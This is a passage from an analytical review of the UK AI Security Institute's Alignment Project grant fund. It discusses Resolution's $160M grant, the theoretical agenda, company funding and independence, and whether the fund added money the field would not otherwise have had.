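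The first round had probably used up the fund's money, and several of the people who ran the fund had left. Irving left the institute to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, for what he described as family reasons. He co-founded Resolution to work on alignment theory. His co-founders were Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, from the institute's alignment team, and researchers from the non-profit Timaeus.

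Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported that Resolution secured the funding six weeks after the first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. At $1.33 to the pound, the full grant is about £120 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. It includes a small budget for outside research, which could cover some of what the missing round would have funded.

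### Theory or urgent experiments

An early comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". This is a concern mainly because time may be short. In an interview with Reed, Irving predicted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in roughly two to three years. A two-year grant from early 2026 would end near the beginning of that period, and the theory would then still have to influence how companies train their models. Resolution concedes that no theoretical non-profit has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale.

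The argument for theory is that experiments cover only the conditions researchers thought to test. Resolution argues that companies' methods work but give little warning of when they will fail. Baines and colleagues found such a failure, which appeared only when they changed 2% of the examples. Two of the fund's advisers, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, argue on The Alignment Project's website that mathematical guarantees are especially suitable where attackers or training itself will search for any weakness. However, Resolution expects to prove guarantees only for training methods, not for neural networks themselves, and those guarantees would depend on assumptions that real systems may not meet.

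AI could speed up theoretical work. Resolution points to the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry as a sign that AI models can now help with serious mathematics. It also warns that choosing the right definitions and theorems takes judgement, and that models' judgement is not yet as good as that of the best researchers.

The institute says the more detailed sections of its agenda reflect what its staff and collaborators had worked on, not which areas matter most. OpenAI offers a better defence of the agenda's breadth, arguing that companies have the models and computing power for large experiments, so outsiders may contribute more by pursuing ideas that would still matter if current methods stopped working. Irving also found that companies' safety teams tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies. A fund of this size would add little by copying them, and the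 midtraining study shows that it can still support practical experiments. The theoretical grants are a reasonable gamble, but they need to produce something that developers can use soon.

### Company money and independence

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the fund and enough for 12 projects of average size. It said the money would not influence the selection process and would pay for projects that had already passed review. This claim is credible for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the institute had shortlisted and assessed the proposals. The same claim would be less reassuring in a later round, which OpenAI could join from the start.

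The rules give funders some influence by letting each score full applications by its own criteria. Anthropic and Amazon, which joined at the launch, could have done this, but the institute has not said whether they did or published any scores from them. The advisory board also has ties to AI companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the adviser Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind.

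The concern goes beyond control over individual projects, because the institute already relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models. Paying for its grants gives them another way to put pressure on it, even if they never use it. Publishing each funder's contribution and scores would make the risk easier to judge.

Some evidence suggests that company money has not silenced criticism. Baines and colleagues cast doubt on a prominent company method and called for developers to be more open about how they train their models. But one study cannot show which proposals the funders discouraged or which researchers decided not to apply.

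### Size and what the fund added

In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questioned whether safety spending could keep up with the industry's growth. The fund is small compared with a large developer's resources. OpenAI used 700,000 processor hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, nearly as much as two average grants.

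The fund was large for its field in 2025. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder in the area, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight research in 2024. The Alignment Project opened with about $20 million and grew to about $36 million, though some of its grants last two years. These figures support Irving's description of alignment at the launch as "under-resourced".

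It is harder to tell whether the same researchers would have found money elsewhere, partly because the institute did not make this a criterion for the Alignment Project, although it had for the Challenge Fund. It judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

The Stanford project suggests that at least some of the work would have gone ahead without the institute's grant. In January 2026, a month before the government announced the awards, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) described a change to the model's design that the funded project will test further. The Simons Foundation, an American funder of science, supported Silverstein's work on that paper. The institute's grant may still have paid for larger tests, or encouraged the team to connect its work with alignment. Coefficient Giving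 helped fund the midtraining study and might otherwise have paid for all of it.

The programme more likely made a real difference for the ELLIS team, whose grant pays for five full-time researchers. The 12 or so projects that OpenAI's contribution could fund probably also needed the programme, since they had passed review but might otherwise have missed the funding cutoff. Even so, some could have found another funder. As with the systemic safety grants, the institute could learn more by following up the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down.
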